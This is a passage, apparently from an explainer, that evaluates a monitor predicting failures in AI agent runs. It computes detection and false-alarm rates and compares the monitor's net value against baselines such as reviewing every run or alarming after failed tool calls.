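| Never flagged | 25 | 1,805 |
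| Total | 100 | 1,900 |

The main measures follow by division:

- Detection rate: (45 + 15 + 15) / 100 = 75%
- Warning before the onset: (45 + 15) / 100 = 60%
- Timely warning: 45 / 100 = 45%
- False-alarm rate: 95 / 1,900 = 5%
- False-alarm ratio: 95 / (75 + 95) = 56%

The monitor met its false-alarm budget, yet more than half of its alarms were false. It classified 94% of the runs correctly, slightly fewer than the 95% it would have got right by never raising an alarm. But it flagged only 8.5% of all runs and caught 75% of the failures, almost nine times as many as the same number of random alarms would have caught.

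To find out whether the alarms are worth having, the company applies the values it fixed beforehand. It would have made 170 reviews at a cost of 1 each and averted 45 failures worth 10 each, for a net value of 450 − 170 = 280. The rivals get the same treatment:

| Policy | Reviews | Failures averted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review every run | 2,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
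| Random alarms on 5% of runs | 100 | about 5 | about −50 |
| Alarm after two failed tool calls | 120 | 30 | 180 |
| The monitor | 170 | 45 | 280 |
| Perfect warning | 100 | 100 | 900 |

The table overstates the value of the random alarms because it assumes that they always come in time. The rule about failed tool calls is the stronger baseline. It would achieve almost two-thirds of the monitor's value without any machine learning, so the monitor adds the remaining 100.

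If the company had ignored timing and counted all 75 detected failures as averted, it would have calculated a value of 580, more than twice the true figure. Luck matters less here. With 100 failures, the 95% interval for the timely-warning rate is about 35% to 55%, so with the same number of alarms, the value would be between roughly 180 and 380.

The 280 is also what the company lost by keeping the monitor silent. That loss is reasonable for a test of this size, but the company could expect to lose about as much again, and would learn much less, if it kept the monitor silent for another 2,000 runs.

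The monitor would lose money if fewer than about 1.3% of runs failed, even if its detection, timely-warning and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The calculation assumes that a timely review always prevents the failure. If reviews worked only half the time, the value would fall to 225 − 170 = 55, and the company would do better without the monitor if they worked less than about 38% of the time. The silent test can't measure how often reviews work, so the company should next start reviewing flagged runs, choosing at random which of the less dangerous ones to review.
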